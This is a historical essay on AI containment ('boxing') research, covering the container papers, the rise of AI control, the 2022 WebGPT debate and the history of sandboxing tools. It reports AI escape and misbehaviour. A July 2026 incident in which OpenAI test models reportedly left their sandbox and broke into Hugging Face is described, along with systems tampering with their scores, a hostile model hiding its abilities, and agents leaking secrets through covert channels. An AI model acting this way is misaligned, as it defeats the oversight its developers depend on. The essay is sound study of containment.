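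The proposal drew 73 comments and a long reply from the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. It suits agents that learn from scratch in a game-like environment, but for labs that trained language models on public text, it was as impractical as the advice in *Guidelines* to keep certain information from an AGI. A follow-up post in June 2023 called for a massive open-source simbox project and received 2 points.

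Yampolskiy also continued to address containment. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide he co-wrote, tells researchers whose work might produce an AGI to take measures against its escape. In advice that would suit a present-day lab, it tells them to assume that a system scoring much higher than expected has broken containment and is altering its score directly.

### The place of containment in research agendas

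The agendas and reviews are a better guide than the post count to what newcomers to AI safety learned to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems in machine learning, including harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Containment is not one of the five and appears in only one sentence, within one of ten suggested approaches to reward hacking. That sentence cites Babcock and colleagues and suggests that a sandbox could separate an agent from its own reward signal. The sandbox is meant to stop the agent from tampering with its score, and the passage does not mention the internet.

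The agenda favoured problems that researchers could study by experiment on the systems of the day, which helps to explain the omission. The team almost certainly knew about boxing, since Paul Christiano, a co-author, had written a post in 2010 about running an unfriendly AI in a cryptographic box. Another of the ten approaches is to plant deliberate weaknesses as tripwires and stop any agent that exploits one, which is close to what the boxing writers had proposed. Dario Amodei, the first author, later co-founded Anthropic, so at least one future head of a lab had co-written a paper that cited the container proposal.

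Coverage of containment shrinks between two versions of a 2018 review. The long version, Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), gives boxing and oracles two short paragraphs in a final group of topics headed "Other". It suggests that boxing may fail against a highly intelligent AGI but "may still be a useful technique for constraining more limited AGIs". It also describes encrypting an AI so that its outputs are encrypted too, letting a person with the key choose which ones to read.

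When Everitt and colleagues shortened the review for a conference, they cut almost all of that group, including the paragraphs on boxing. The conference version mentions a "sandboxed AGI", crediting the idea to an agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, but that sandbox is meant to protect the AI from outside attackers. A diagram in this version compares the problems in nine agendas. The entries closest to boxing are oracles, in the agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer's hardware), in the Berkeley agenda.

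Little had changed by the time labs were building agents. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The research directions that most excited them were interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing models from the outside, and governance. Excessive reliance on theory was a common answer when they were asked what mistakes the field had made, but neglect of containment was not. The sample was small and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. It did include Ryan Greenblatt, who was about to publish the first paper on AI control, yet control was not among the research directions that most excited the group.

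*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) has a subsection on confinement and sandboxing. It takes its practical guidance from Babcock and colleagues, whose work was by then seven years old, which suggests that nobody had written a better manual since. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes sandboxing among its security measures and treats defending against a misaligned AI as an especially young area of security, although people had been discussing the problem since 2002.

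### The money and the missing container

Two backers paid for the container project and are thanked in both of its papers: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded a great deal of AI safety work, and Effective Altruism Ventures, a short-lived scheme that connected new charitable projects with donors. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Yampolskiy also thanks Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, for part of his funding. Neither paper gives an amount.

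The Future of Life Institute also supported Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda that passed over containment. Since the institute also funded a researcher who co-wrote the papers promoting containment, it is hard to argue that donors shut boxing out. They funded a first round of boxing research, but there is no sign of a second.

There is also no sign that anyone built the container, publicly released a prototype or received a later grant for it. AISI wrote its own toolkit when it needed sandboxes for testing models. Kramár joined DeepMind, where he has published on interpretability, and Babcock went to work on the LessWrong website. Yampolskiy kept writing about AI risk but increasingly doubted that anyone could control a powerful system. His *On Controllability of AI* concludes that powerful AI systems are "uncontainable", which weakens the case for funding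 a container.

The plan needed several programmers for several years, but none of its three authors stayed to carry it out. It is unclear whether more money would have changed this. A funded team would have had few users in 2018, and any machine-learning libraries it hardened might have been out of date before the first commercial agents arrived. By then, newer libraries had replaced Torch and Theano, two of those named in the plans.

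### How AI control began

AI control started as the project of one organisation, Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which began publishing on it in late 2023. Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Kshitij Sachan and Fabien Roger wrote the first paper, and Roger later collected Redwood's early posts. According to Redwood's *AI control reading list*, the basic idea "is obvious and has been discussed for ages", but few people had explored it systematically before.

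Writers on boxing had mostly argued about superintelligence, whereas Redwood Research told labs that they could control the first highly useful systems without a fundamental research breakthrough. AI control covers models already in use as well as those being tested, and the people who developed it generally accept that it would not contain a system far more capable than humans.

Institutions formed quickly around AI control, which Redwood Research had introduced. In about January 2024, a LessWrong user created a separate tag for it. By 2025, AISI and Anthropic had dedicated control teams, although *ControlConf 2026* describes the field at that point as mostly scattered papers and a few blog posts, and a year later as "a real field". No lab or government body ever had a team dedicated to boxing.

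Funding is harder to trace, because funders rarely separate control from other safety research. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, began supporting Redwood in 2021, before Redwood turned to control. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and raised the total to £27 million when it announced the first 60 grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. This money is for alignment research in general, so only some of it will reach control. Still, AI companies are now among the funders, whereas the acknowledgments in the 2016 containment papers named no AI company.

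Computer-security researchers reached similar conclusions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that engineers should treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. It examines eleven real attacks on agents and explains how established security principles could have prevented them. It describes making the model more robust as the dominant approach in the field, but argues that this is insufficient on its own. Babcock and colleagues had wanted cybersecurity specialists to take up containment, and by 2026 some had, though they were thinking mostly about attackers who hijack an agent.

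### Abandoned, paused or renamed

Boxing research was partly renamed "control". Shlegeris's 2024 post on whether catching an AI trying to escape would persuade developers to slow down is the third most popular on LessWrong's list for the boxing tag, with 319 points. *How to safely use an optimizer*, also from 2024, is tagged both boxing and control. The two subjects share readers and some questions.

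However, the old name lost its appeal. In *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*, posted on LessWrong in February 2025, Oliver Kuperman asked why the field concentrated on alignment when even partial containment provides more time. He suggested training staff to resist persuasion, having them work in shifts to limit their exposure, and keeping the people who talk to the AI away from the means of releasing it. The post got one point and three comments. In one comment, Turchin said he thought most of the ideas in his own multilevel design were unlikely to work any more, because companies now run many copies of a model at once and publish the weights of other models for anyone to download.

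Control inherited only part of boxing research. Its founders kept the hostile model as a threat and the interest in systems near human level, but had little use for restricted answers or gatekeeper games. They also did not continue the container project, since neither its researchers nor any code passed to Redwood. The engineering work was therefore paused rather than renamed, and even "paused" overstates the progress of a project that produced two papers and, as far as anyone can tell, no software.

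The length of the pause depends on what counts as resuming. Almost six and a half years passed between *Guidelines*, in July 2017, and Redwood's first control paper, in December 2023. If resuming means publishing a toolkit for sandboxing AI models under evaluation, the pause lasted about eight years, until AISI described its own in August 2025. Starting from Punoxysm's 2014 post, one could argue that nine years passed before anyone pursued its main idea systematically, although that includes the period when Babcock and colleagues were writing.

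For most of those years labs had few agents to contain, so the pause did little harm at the time. The harm may have come later. If the container project had continued from 2017, it would have had about four years of development and outside review by about 2021, when labs began to give language models tools such as web browsers.

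## What researchers and lab staff said about boxing at the time

OpenAI's staff knew the boxing argument when they first let a language model browse the live web in 2021, and they rejected it. They explained their reasons in writing, and critics replied publicly. This exchange is the most direct evidence on the question of norms, because people were finally using the boxing argument to object to a specific system.

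### What WebGPT could do

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) described a version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, that looked things up before answering a question. At each step, the model received a text summary containing the question and part of the current web page. It replied with one of a few commands, which let it search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, save a quotation or stop. The software ignored anything else the model wrote. The model then composed an answer from its saved quotations.

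WebGPT learned from about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. The team collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. The best version tried each question 64 times and kept the answer that the second model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time. Each attempt could include up to 100 commands, so one question could produce as many as 6,400, too many for a person to approve one by one.

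WebGPT's list of commands served as its box. It had no command for filling in a form, so the model could not directly post a comment or edit a page. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model that could use forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training would probably reinforce this if the model stumbled on it. They judged the risk from WebGPT's effects on the world to be very low, since it could only search and follow existing links and seemed far too weak to use those abilities to gain wider access. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the approach brought new risks during training, because the model was already using the live web while it learned.

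The limit on WebGPT was a little weaker than it sounds, because it depended partly on whether websites followed the convention that fetching a page should change nothing. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that many sites ignore this convention, so following a link can log a user out or delete a file.

The paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Harms's *Crystal Society*, a 2016 novel about an AI, on the danger from more capable models. Its discussion of web access does not cite the container papers of Babcock and colleagues, then four and five years old, but it suggests tripwire tests, an idea from the boxing literature. It also argues that the burden of proving web access safe should rise as models improve. The team therefore knew of the ideas, though perhaps not the engineering proposals. The paper credits two people with computer security support and one with networking, which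 suggests that ordinary security staff did at least some of the isolation work.

Like OpenAI's WebGPT, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 and Google's LaMDA sent queries to the web, VentureBeat reported. Meta's researchers published their work about six months before WebGPT, though their system only received documents from a search engine and could not click on links. If OpenAI had refused to let models browse, that alone might not have delayed browsing by very much.

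### Hilton's defence

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's four joint leaders, explained why he thought the work was worth doing. A section headed "AI unboxing" addresses the worry that such projects let AI "out of the box" by encouraging research in which models act on the outside world. Hilton thought the worry deserved to be taken seriously but that the case for it was weak.

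He mainly argued that as models become more capable, they need less access to the world to do harm, so only heavy restrictions give much safety, and these burden research in ways that are hard to justify. He wanted researchers to assess the risks conservatively before each project and to monitor the model. He saw this as a benefit of the project, since it would reveal problems while the stakes were low and give the organisation practice at handling them. If the worry later turned out to be more serious, he thought researchers could pursue truthful AI in ways that involved less contact with the outside world.

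The argument about the burden of boxing shows that a very capable system would need a very tight box, but not that a loose box is useless for a weak system. Hilton's own team had relied on a fairly loose box for WebGPT, a model of moderate ability. In their paper, they judged the risk very low because WebGPT had no access to forms, a moderate restriction that hindered the project very little.

Hilton also considered a better objection, that there might be a period when AI could do serious damage but could not yet escape from a sandbox, and that careless precedents set now could make that period more dangerous. He was not persuaded, but said he would like to hear a stronger version of the argument. He also named one "bright line", training models on tasks that require real-world side effects, and advised careful thought before crossing it.

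The period he described is the one Punoxysm had written about in 2014 and Redwood Research took up again at the end of 2023. Between those years, almost nobody was working out the argument Hilton had asked to hear. If neglect damaged norms at all, it could plausibly have done so here.

### The August 2022 exchange

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took up the argument there in August 2022. He described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet", meaning that OpenAI was training a model by trial and reward while it was connected to the live web. He considered this direction about the worst available in terms of immediate risk, though he did not think GPT-3 with a browser was dangerous. He expected that the project's main effect would be to encourage others to copy it. He saw the problem as training a model in a setting that strongly rewards agency and where its actions can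 have permanent side effects, and he preferred that description to talk of letting an AI out of a box.

His description fits only part of the project. Nakano and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, but it helped only slightly, and they did not use it in the three models they mainly tested. Paul Christiano, who defended the project in the same discussion, said that the rewards came from human judgements of the browsing and the answers, not from anything that happened later on the web.

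Habryka then read Hilton as arguing that even slight access would eventually be dangerous, so restrictions would have to be severe, and that OpenAI would not impose them because they were inconvenient. Habryka agreed that boxing is a burden, but thought a leading lab ought to accept it. He also thought partial restrictions would help, because a model without web access would find it harder to form an accurate picture of the world or learn how to manipulate people. He thought most plans for aligning AI already assumed the period that Hilton had doubted, since they involved confining models that nobody fully trusted and having them help with alignment research.

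The WebGPT paper thanks Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Christiano had written about cryptographic boxes in 2010. He thought most of the catastrophic risk came from making models smarter, especially in ways that people do not understand. A model without web access can do less useful work, so a developer might compensate by building a smarter one. Christiano preferred a slightly less intelligent model with more freedom to act.

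Christiano also thought a norm against giving AI web access might do harm. If people believed that a box made a dangerous AI acceptable, they would let AI become more powerful before treating it as a threat, and then a single leak could be catastrophic. He thought a useful AI would have better opportunities to cause trouble than a browser, such as access to a lab's internal systems and a role in building its successors. He compared the situation to handing someone a knife. In his view, developers should not build an AI that would stab them when they turned their backs, and a rule that all knives must be plastic would mostly distract them from that.

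Like Hilton, he saw value in small failures. He thought that if a successor to WebGPT cheated to get a better score, people would learn from the example with almost no direct harm. Habryka accepted the general case for discovering risky behaviour early, but said that such work needed strong safeguards and a clear statement that researchers should soon stop doing it. He did not think the WebGPT team had made that clear.

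Their estimates also differed widely, and neither had measurements to support them. Christiano thought WebGPT accounted for less than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka suggested 1% as a more reasonable starting point, because he estimated that the project took up 4–5% of the research staff. Some of this gap arose because Christiano was counting only direct risk. He said that if they included indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI to raise money, he would probably move back towards the project's share of the company's work.

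Christiano was open to changing his mind. He said the most sensible forms of boxing concerned details of how developers train a model, and that cutting off the web made relatively little sense. He also asked whether Habryka could link to anyone who had argued that keeping AI off the internet was useful for safety. Twenty years after Yudkowsky's first AI-box games, Christiano, who had thought about boxing for more than a decade, did not know of a good written case for its most obvious form. He and Habryka needed an estimate of how much safety a given restriction would add for a system of a given ability, and the older literature had not provided one.

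#### Whether the labs were relying on boxing

Habryka said that his conversations with people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had left him pessimistic, because their plans seemed to depend on strategies that resembled boxing. Another participant asked whom he had been talking to. This person could not name anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, but said they did not know those labs well. They knew of a small minority at DeepMind who thought about it, but doubted that even those people saw it as a major part of the plan.

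Habryka cited a recent OpenAI post about using AI for alignment research, which said that such models would not need unrestricted access to the internet. The other participant took this to mean keeping a model offline during training so that it would turn out aligned, rather than using a box to contain a model that was already hostile. Two well-informed people could therefore disagree in 2022 about whether the same labs were depending on boxes or ignoring them. Both may have been partly right, since a lab can assume that restrictions will protect it without assigning anyone to work on them.

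### How much weight Christiano's account can bear

Christiano said that he had talked to the WebGPT team early on, when they were wondering whether the risks were significant, and had told them they clearly were not. He believed that more convincing arguments about harm would probably have stopped the project. When asked to confirm this, he was more cautious. He said the discussions had been informal, and he could not remember which took place early and which around the time of publication. He added that he had only an indirect view of OpenAI's decision-making and that his conclusions were guesses. He thought most of the influence would have come from team members changing their own minds.

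Christiano thought WebGPT was a special case because arguments against training it were unusually likely to affect the decision, partly due to Hilton's involvement. He feared that OpenAI was fairly likely to do other risky things despite good arguments against them.

If his account is roughly right, the OpenAI team considered the boxing objection, asked for advice and concluded that web access added little risk to a weak model. They were probably right about that, since even Habryka did not think WebGPT itself was dangerous. The account also gives some support to the idea that labs would have used boxing research, which otherwise looks like the weakest part of the claim about delay. But it concerns a research prototype whose leaders cared about AI risk, so it is weaker evidence about how labs would have treated a product with paying customers.

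There are reasons to discount this evidence. Christiano had helped suggest the project and was defending it eight months after publication. People also tend to remember their own advice as more influential than it was. Forum comments don't show who approved WebGPT, what the security staff insisted on, whether anyone objected in private or whether a manager would actually have cancelled the project. People who argue on LessWrong are also unrepresentative of those who build AI systems, and an engineer who had never heard of boxing would not have joined in. Emails, design documents or interviews with the security staff would be much better evidence.

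The participants also mostly discussed whether a model should have web access, and said little about how a lab might isolate one that did. The participant who disagreed with Habryka about the labs mentioned that a lab could train a model offline and connect it only at deployment. OpenAI could have tried something similar by training WebGPT on a stored copy of the web. Someone would have had to build the copy, and it would have gone out of date, but it would have met much of Habryka's objection, which was largely about training on the live internet. A group with several years' experience building containers for AI might well have proposed this before the project started.

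### ChatGPT plugins, and whether anyone had asked

In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) quotes the company's safety notes in *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*. From the start, OpenAI ran the code in a secured environment without internet access. The company admitted that this made the feature less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

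Browsing had a lighter restriction, much like WebGPT's. The model could request pages but not send anything. LessWrong user throwaway2367 found it funny to imagine Yudkowsky reading that assurance, and pointed out that a hostile successor could hide its abilities until OpenAI had given it the same access. *WebGPT* had argued that the burden of proof should rise with capability. Fifteen months later, a much more capable model had about the same limit on its browsing and could now use outside services. One commenter complained that it could open private files and make purchases, which comes close to Hilton's bright line. OpenAI may have demanded more proof of safety internally than it had for WebGPT, but nobody in these discussions could know.

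Mowshowitz agreed that the restrictions were real but said a user might get around them with a different plugin. He also thought plugins added little new risk, because developers could already connect GPT-4 to almost anything through OpenAI's API. A reader replied that OpenAI had trained the model specifically to use plugins, which no customer could do. Mowshowitz's point still counts against the idea that a containment norm would have changed much in 2023, because a norm that covered only ChatGPT would have left out every product that other developers built on the same model.

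In a comment in this debate, Lone Pine blamed early critics of boxing for discouraging technologists. Lone Pine ended the comment by saying that it is strange to complain about labs not containing their models when "no one ever said" they needed to.

Taken literally, this is wrong. Babcock and colleagues had said so in 2016 and 2017, and Habryka had written only seven months earlier that OpenAI should set an example, which he hoped would include boxing. But two papers and some forum comments put little pressure on a company. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion made the claim more carefully, arguing that labs had no reason to fear criticism for doing without containment because safety researchers were not campaigning for it. With some pressure, the commenter said, labs might at least have published their precautions, such as running every agent in a virtual machine, and explained how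 they knew that nothing could leak out. Someone replied that this misdescribed the history, since most people agreed that no box would hold for long but had never agreed that using one to gain a few months or years was pointless. The posts and papers fit both comments, since boxing had defenders throughout but none of them organised a campaign.

One of several people who replied to Lone Pine had proposed, the year before, training a model on data that contained nothing about humans or computers, testing it in a sandbox and selling harmless products such as games. By this account, safety researchers answered that the plan sounded risky and would not work for extremely superhuman systems, but a few months later they thought it sounded reasonable compared with what companies were doing. The claim that neglect delayed sandboxing depends on dismissals like this one. The report is first-hand, but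 it comes from the person whose idea was dismissed, who told it as a satirical dialogue.

Another commenter called the failure to pursue simulated boxes like Cannell's the alignment community's largest failure so far, but conceded that OpenAI and its competitors would probably have resisted anyway because they wanted as much capability as they could get. Someone had made a similar point about WebGPT, saying that the kind of organisation able to build AGI is not inclined to use boxing. A third commenter blamed Yudkowsky for treating any flawed safety measure as worthless, when an imperfect one might have slowed things down or given more warning.

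OpenAI's behaviour later that year suggests that it would accept some restrictions when outsiders could point to a specific problem. According to Fortune (2023), the company released web browsing for ChatGPT in June and quickly withdrew it because it was getting past paywalls and privacy settings. It had brought browsing back by October. Advocates of boxing had never had such a problem to point to, because their argument concerned what some future model might do.

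### Reactions after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their sandbox and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Scott Alexander (2026) collected the reactions in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that the company had paused training. Alexander could not understand Altman's surprise, because Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have expected an incident like this.

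Altman already knew the general argument, but only a real break-in made it persuasive, which makes it harder to believe that a few more boxing papers would have changed the minds of OpenAI's leaders. Hilton and Christiano said in 2022 that people would learn more from visible failures than from precautions, and they seem to have been right about that. Alexander has come to a similar view, that most people do not accept that an obvious problem will happen until it does. But Hilton had hoped people would learn while the stakes were still low, and this lesson involved a break-in at another company.

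Beth Barnes, who helped suggest WebGPT and now works at METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI some credit. She argued that when a company tests models that rarely refuse requests, everyone learns what the most capable systems can do, while the company takes on the risk that a model will misbehave. Her view is close to Hilton's argument for exposing risks, but under either argument the tests still need a good sandbox.

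Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned against treating the incident as proof that alignment training fails, because he suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models involved any such training. Alexander notes that this is only a guess. OpenAI had made the narrower statement that the unreleased model lacked the filters that normally stop dangerous hacking. If Shlegeris is right, the incident exposes a gap in Christiano's case against boxing. Christiano had said that developers should not build an AI they could not trust with a knife. A lab that tests a model before alignment training has no reason to trust it yet, so it depends heavily on the sandbox during those tests.

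## Where sandboxing tools came from and how slowly other software adopted them

The tools that now isolate AI agents come mostly from companies that rent out computers, though the theory behind the tools is older. These companies had to run untrusted customers' code on shared machines, so they would have had good reason to build strong boundaries even if nobody had written about boxing an AI.

### Lampson's confinement problem

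In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto asked how to stop a borrowed program from passing on its user's secrets. For example, a customer might run someone else's tax program on confidential accounts. The program's owner needs a copy of the customer's bill but must not see the accounts. Lampson treated the basic sandbox as more or less solved, since designers already knew how to stop an untrusted program from reading or changing files without permission. He was interested in what a program could still leak while obeying those rules.

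For example, if the bill can be any whole number of cents from $10.00 to $20.23, there are 1,024 possible amounts, so a dishonest program could hide 10 bits about the accounts in the total. Yampolskiy's restricted answers for a boxed AI, 39 years later, use the same arithmetic. A program can also send data through things that nobody intended for communication, such as how busy the computer is. Lampson called these covert channels. They may carry data very slowly, but he pointed out that a suitable code can send a message reliably however faint the effect is.

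Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but almost no useful program could run that way, since even opening a file involves a call to the operating system. Lampson proposed instead that anything a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. The customer, not the program, should determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill from published prices, and the program's owner could only accept or reject it. The operating system would enforce the customer's choices for the covert channels, if necessary by slowing the program down. Lampson expected this enforcement to be inefficient, and suggested that designers could instead limit how much each covert channel can carry, which would be more efficient.

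Security specialists kept working on the problem. In 1993 the US government's National Computer Security Center published a manual on finding covert channels, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*. Commercial sandboxes mainly restricted cruder routes, through files, other programs and the network.

### Who built the tools, and for whom

An early ancestor of the container is chroot, which Bell Labs included in its 1979 edition of Unix. It presents one folder to a program as if it were the whole disk. Klara Systems, a company that supports the operating system FreeBSD, quotes the programmer Poul-Henning Kamp as saying that chroot "was never intended to be a security mechanism". Chroot hides files outside that folder, but the program can still detect and interfere with other programs on the machine.

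Kamp closed those gaps with the jail, which first shipped in FreeBSD 4.0. *Jails* (Kamp and Watson, 2000) explains that Unix has an all-powerful administrator account called root, and that a jail lets someone be root inside a partition without any power outside it. A program in a jail can reach only that jail's files, processes and network services. The hosting business ServeTheWeb paid for the work and donated it to FreeBSD. Kamp and Watson report that internet service providers soon became the main users, because a jail let them sell each customer something that behaved like a separate server.

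A program must go through the kernel to open a file or contact another computer, and a system-call filter blocks some of those requests. Andrea Arcangeli wrote the first version of Linux's filter, seccomp, in 2005 for a scheme in which people would rent out their idle processors to strangers. Babcock and colleagues describe this version as limiting a program, once it turns the filter on, to reading, writing and closing files it has already opened. That suits pure calculation but very little else. In 2012 Will Drewry of Google added a version that checks each request against rules the developer has written, and Google's Chrome browser became one of its main users.

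Virtual machines, which are simulated computers, go back to the 1960s, when IBM used them to share one mainframe among many people. If a program inside a virtual machine tries something that would affect the real computer, the processor hands control to the hypervisor, which carries out the request on simulated hardware. VMware brought the technique to ordinary PCs in 1999, at first largely for developers who needed several operating systems on one computer. In 2006 Amazon began renting out virtual machines by the hour, and from then on hypervisors separated companies that might be competitors or criminals.

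Containers became popular because they were convenient. Google engineers built one of their main components, cgroups, which limits how much memory and processor time a group of programs can use. Docker, released by the hosting company dotCloud in 2013, made it easy to pack an application with everything it needs and run it anywhere. Containers were less secure than many users assumed. When Google released gVisor in May 2018, *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime* (Lacasse, 2018) warned that many experts advised against running untrusted code in plain containers, because a container exposes so much of the kernel.

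gVisor puts a second kernel in between. LWN's *Google launches the gVisor container runtime* (2018) describes this kernel as an ordinary program with no special privileges, written in a language that prevents many common memory errors. It answers most of the contained program's requests itself. In about 2020 it supported 237 kinds of system call but needed only 53 kinds from the real kernel, so an attacker who took over gVisor would still face a much smaller opening into the host. Google used it to run customers' code in its cloud. Brewer (2020), in *gVisor*, reports that a newly disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel did not affect customers of the Google products built on it.

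Amazon's cloud division, AWS, built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short pieces of customers' code on demand. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), AWS judged containers too weak for Lambda when it built the service and used full virtual machines, but these could not scale as fast as customers later wanted. Firecracker, released in November 2018, leaves out everything this code does not need, including support for displays and USB devices. It has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a widely used equivalent. A small virtual machine starts in less than an eighth of a second and adds under 5 MiB of memory. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* describes customers' code as both "sacred", so AWS must leave it alone, and "malicious", so AWS must defend against it.

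### Which way the influence ran

Boxing research cannot have influenced virtual machines, chroot or jails, because all three existed before Yudkowsky's first AI-box games in 2002. It probably had no influence on the later tools either. Arcangeli and Drewry wrote none of the boxing papers, and neither did Agache, Brooker and their six co-authors, who presented Firecracker in *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (2020). In their slides, they trace Firecracker's code to crosvm, a virtual-machine program that Google wrote for Chromebooks. When AWS announced Firecracker, it explained the project only by the needs of cloud customers and did not mention AI.

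Engineers do not always cite what they read, so the lack of a citation to AI boxing research proves little by itself. But Firecracker and gVisor both had a paying market and obvious technical predecessors, and these explain nearly all of their development without any influence from boxing theory.

Boxing researchers borrowed heavily from computer security. Yampolskiy called his subject the "AI confinement problem", and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) treats it as a generalisation of Lampson's confinement problem. The *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* repeats two of Lampson's rules almost word for word, 51 years after he wrote them. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) gives seccomp, the Chrome sandbox and Capsicum (a FreeBSD tool that Watson helped to write) as examples of process sandboxes. For intrusion detection, it cites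 a 2003 design co-written by Mendel Rosenblum, a co-founder of VMware. Its 69 references do not include Lampson.

In 2025, ideas from the boxing literature began to reach systems researchers. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) presented *Guillotine*, a hypervisor for hostile AIs, at a workshop for operating-systems researchers and cited Yampolskiy's 2012 paper as an overview of boxing. They believed they were the first to work out AI confinement in detail at the level of computer systems. They cited neither of the container papers by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, the most practical work the boxing literature had produced, and do not seem to have built on that work, although *Guidelines* had come out eight years earlier.

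### What the tools lacked

gVisor and Firecracker were both free to download by the end of 2018, so labs very likely had the means to isolate an agent. But these tools were designed to protect a cloud provider and its other customers from one customer's code. If the code deletes that customer's own files, the sandbox has still worked as intended. People who use a coding agent worry about those files, and they have often given the agent their passwords too. Even with these tools, someone has to decide what to put inside the sandbox and what the agent may do with it.

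AWS's promise to leave customers' code alone also conflicts with AI control, which requires monitoring as much as possible. In Guillotine, Mickens and colleagues would let the hypervisor pause a model at any moment, read its memory and change its intermediate calculations. They don't explain how to recognise bad behaviour, and assume a separate detector will report it. Ordinary cloud tools did not include such a detector either.

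Other gaps are in the hardware. On a normal processor, the hypervisor and the program it confines share caches and other internal parts, which can leak information between them. This is a modern version of Lampson's covert channels, and it could help a model learn how its sandbox works. In Guillotine, which would require new chips, the model and the hypervisor run on separate processor cores, and no wiring connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's own memory. The model sends its requests through a separate shared area, where the hypervisor examines them. *Guidelines* had already listed specialised hardware in 2017 among the measures a responsible team might accept.

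Firecracker also does not support graphics processors. A lab could use it to run an agent's commands, but not to confine a large model that depends on those processors.

Cloud tools also don't specify who may loosen the restrictions. Guillotine has seven administrators. Any three can tighten the model's isolation, but five must agree to relax it, in case the model has manipulated some of them. Yudkowsky had listed something similar, a committee vote on releasing the AI, among the variants of his game.

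A capable agent also weakens Lampson's less demanding alternative, which is to limit how much information gets out. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that such a limit does not necessarily limit the harm. For example, an agent that a hospital has given a patient's full record might be able to leak only one bit. An ordinary faulty program would probably leak something meaningless, but an agent working with an accomplice could use that bit to reveal whether the patient has a particular diagnosis, provided both understand which diagnosis matters. The limit protects the patient only if the agent is not choosing what to leak, if the two have no shared idea of what to reveal, or if the limit is too tight even for that one answer. The argument is theoretical and applies best where a single fact would cause most of the harm. It is also a problem for Yampolskiy's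 restricted answers, which rely on the same kind of limit.

The first commercial coding agents did not need most of this tooling, so the claim that labs lacked tools is plausible mainly for labs that suspect their own models are hostile.

### How long browsers took

Web browsers are a useful comparison because they also had to run code from strangers, and nobody had neglected the theory. Netscape Navigator 2.0 began running programs from web pages in 1995–96, more than twenty years after Lampson's note. Its makers knew this was risky. Java programs ran inside a language-based sandbox meant to keep them away from the user's files, and researchers at Princeton reported serious holes in it in 1996.

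A strong browser sandbox is designed to protect users even though security holes will keep appearing in the code that handles web pages. It runs that code in a separate process, and the operating system denies the process access to almost everything, so an attacker who takes it over still cannot reach the user's files.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Netscape Navigator 2.0 runs Java and JavaScript from web pages |
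| 1996 | Internet Explorer 3 runs downloaded ActiveX programs with the user's full rights, relying on signatures and prompts |
| 2007 | Internet Explorer 7 on Windows Vista stops page code from changing most files, but not from reading them |
| 2008 | Chrome launches with a strong sandbox |
| 2011 | Safari adds one on the Mac |
| 2015 | Microsoft's new browser, Edge, has one by default |
| 2016–17 | Firefox introduces one and gradually tightens it |

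The first major browser with a strong sandbox arrived about 12 years after browsers began running untrusted code in 1996, and the last to add one did so after about 21 years. Counting from 1996 is a little unfair, because home versions of Windows did not properly separate one program's rights from another's until Windows XP in 2001. The delays from 2001 are about 7 and 16 years.

Browser makers eventually adopted sandboxing for several reasons. By the mid-2000s, criminals were routinely infecting computers through web pages, and visiting the page was enough. Google was writing a new browser, Chrome, and could divide it into separate processes from the start, which also meant that one crashed page need not bring down the rest. The difference then became visible at Pwn2Own, an annual hacking contest where contestants repeatedly broke into Chrome's rivals but did not break into Chrome until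 2012.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, knew about the idea but was slow to adopt it. It began dividing Firefox into processes in 2009, shelved most of the project in 2011 and returned to it in 2013. The change threatened to break many popular add-ons, which assumed that the whole browser was a single process. More papers on sandboxing would not have made that work much easier.

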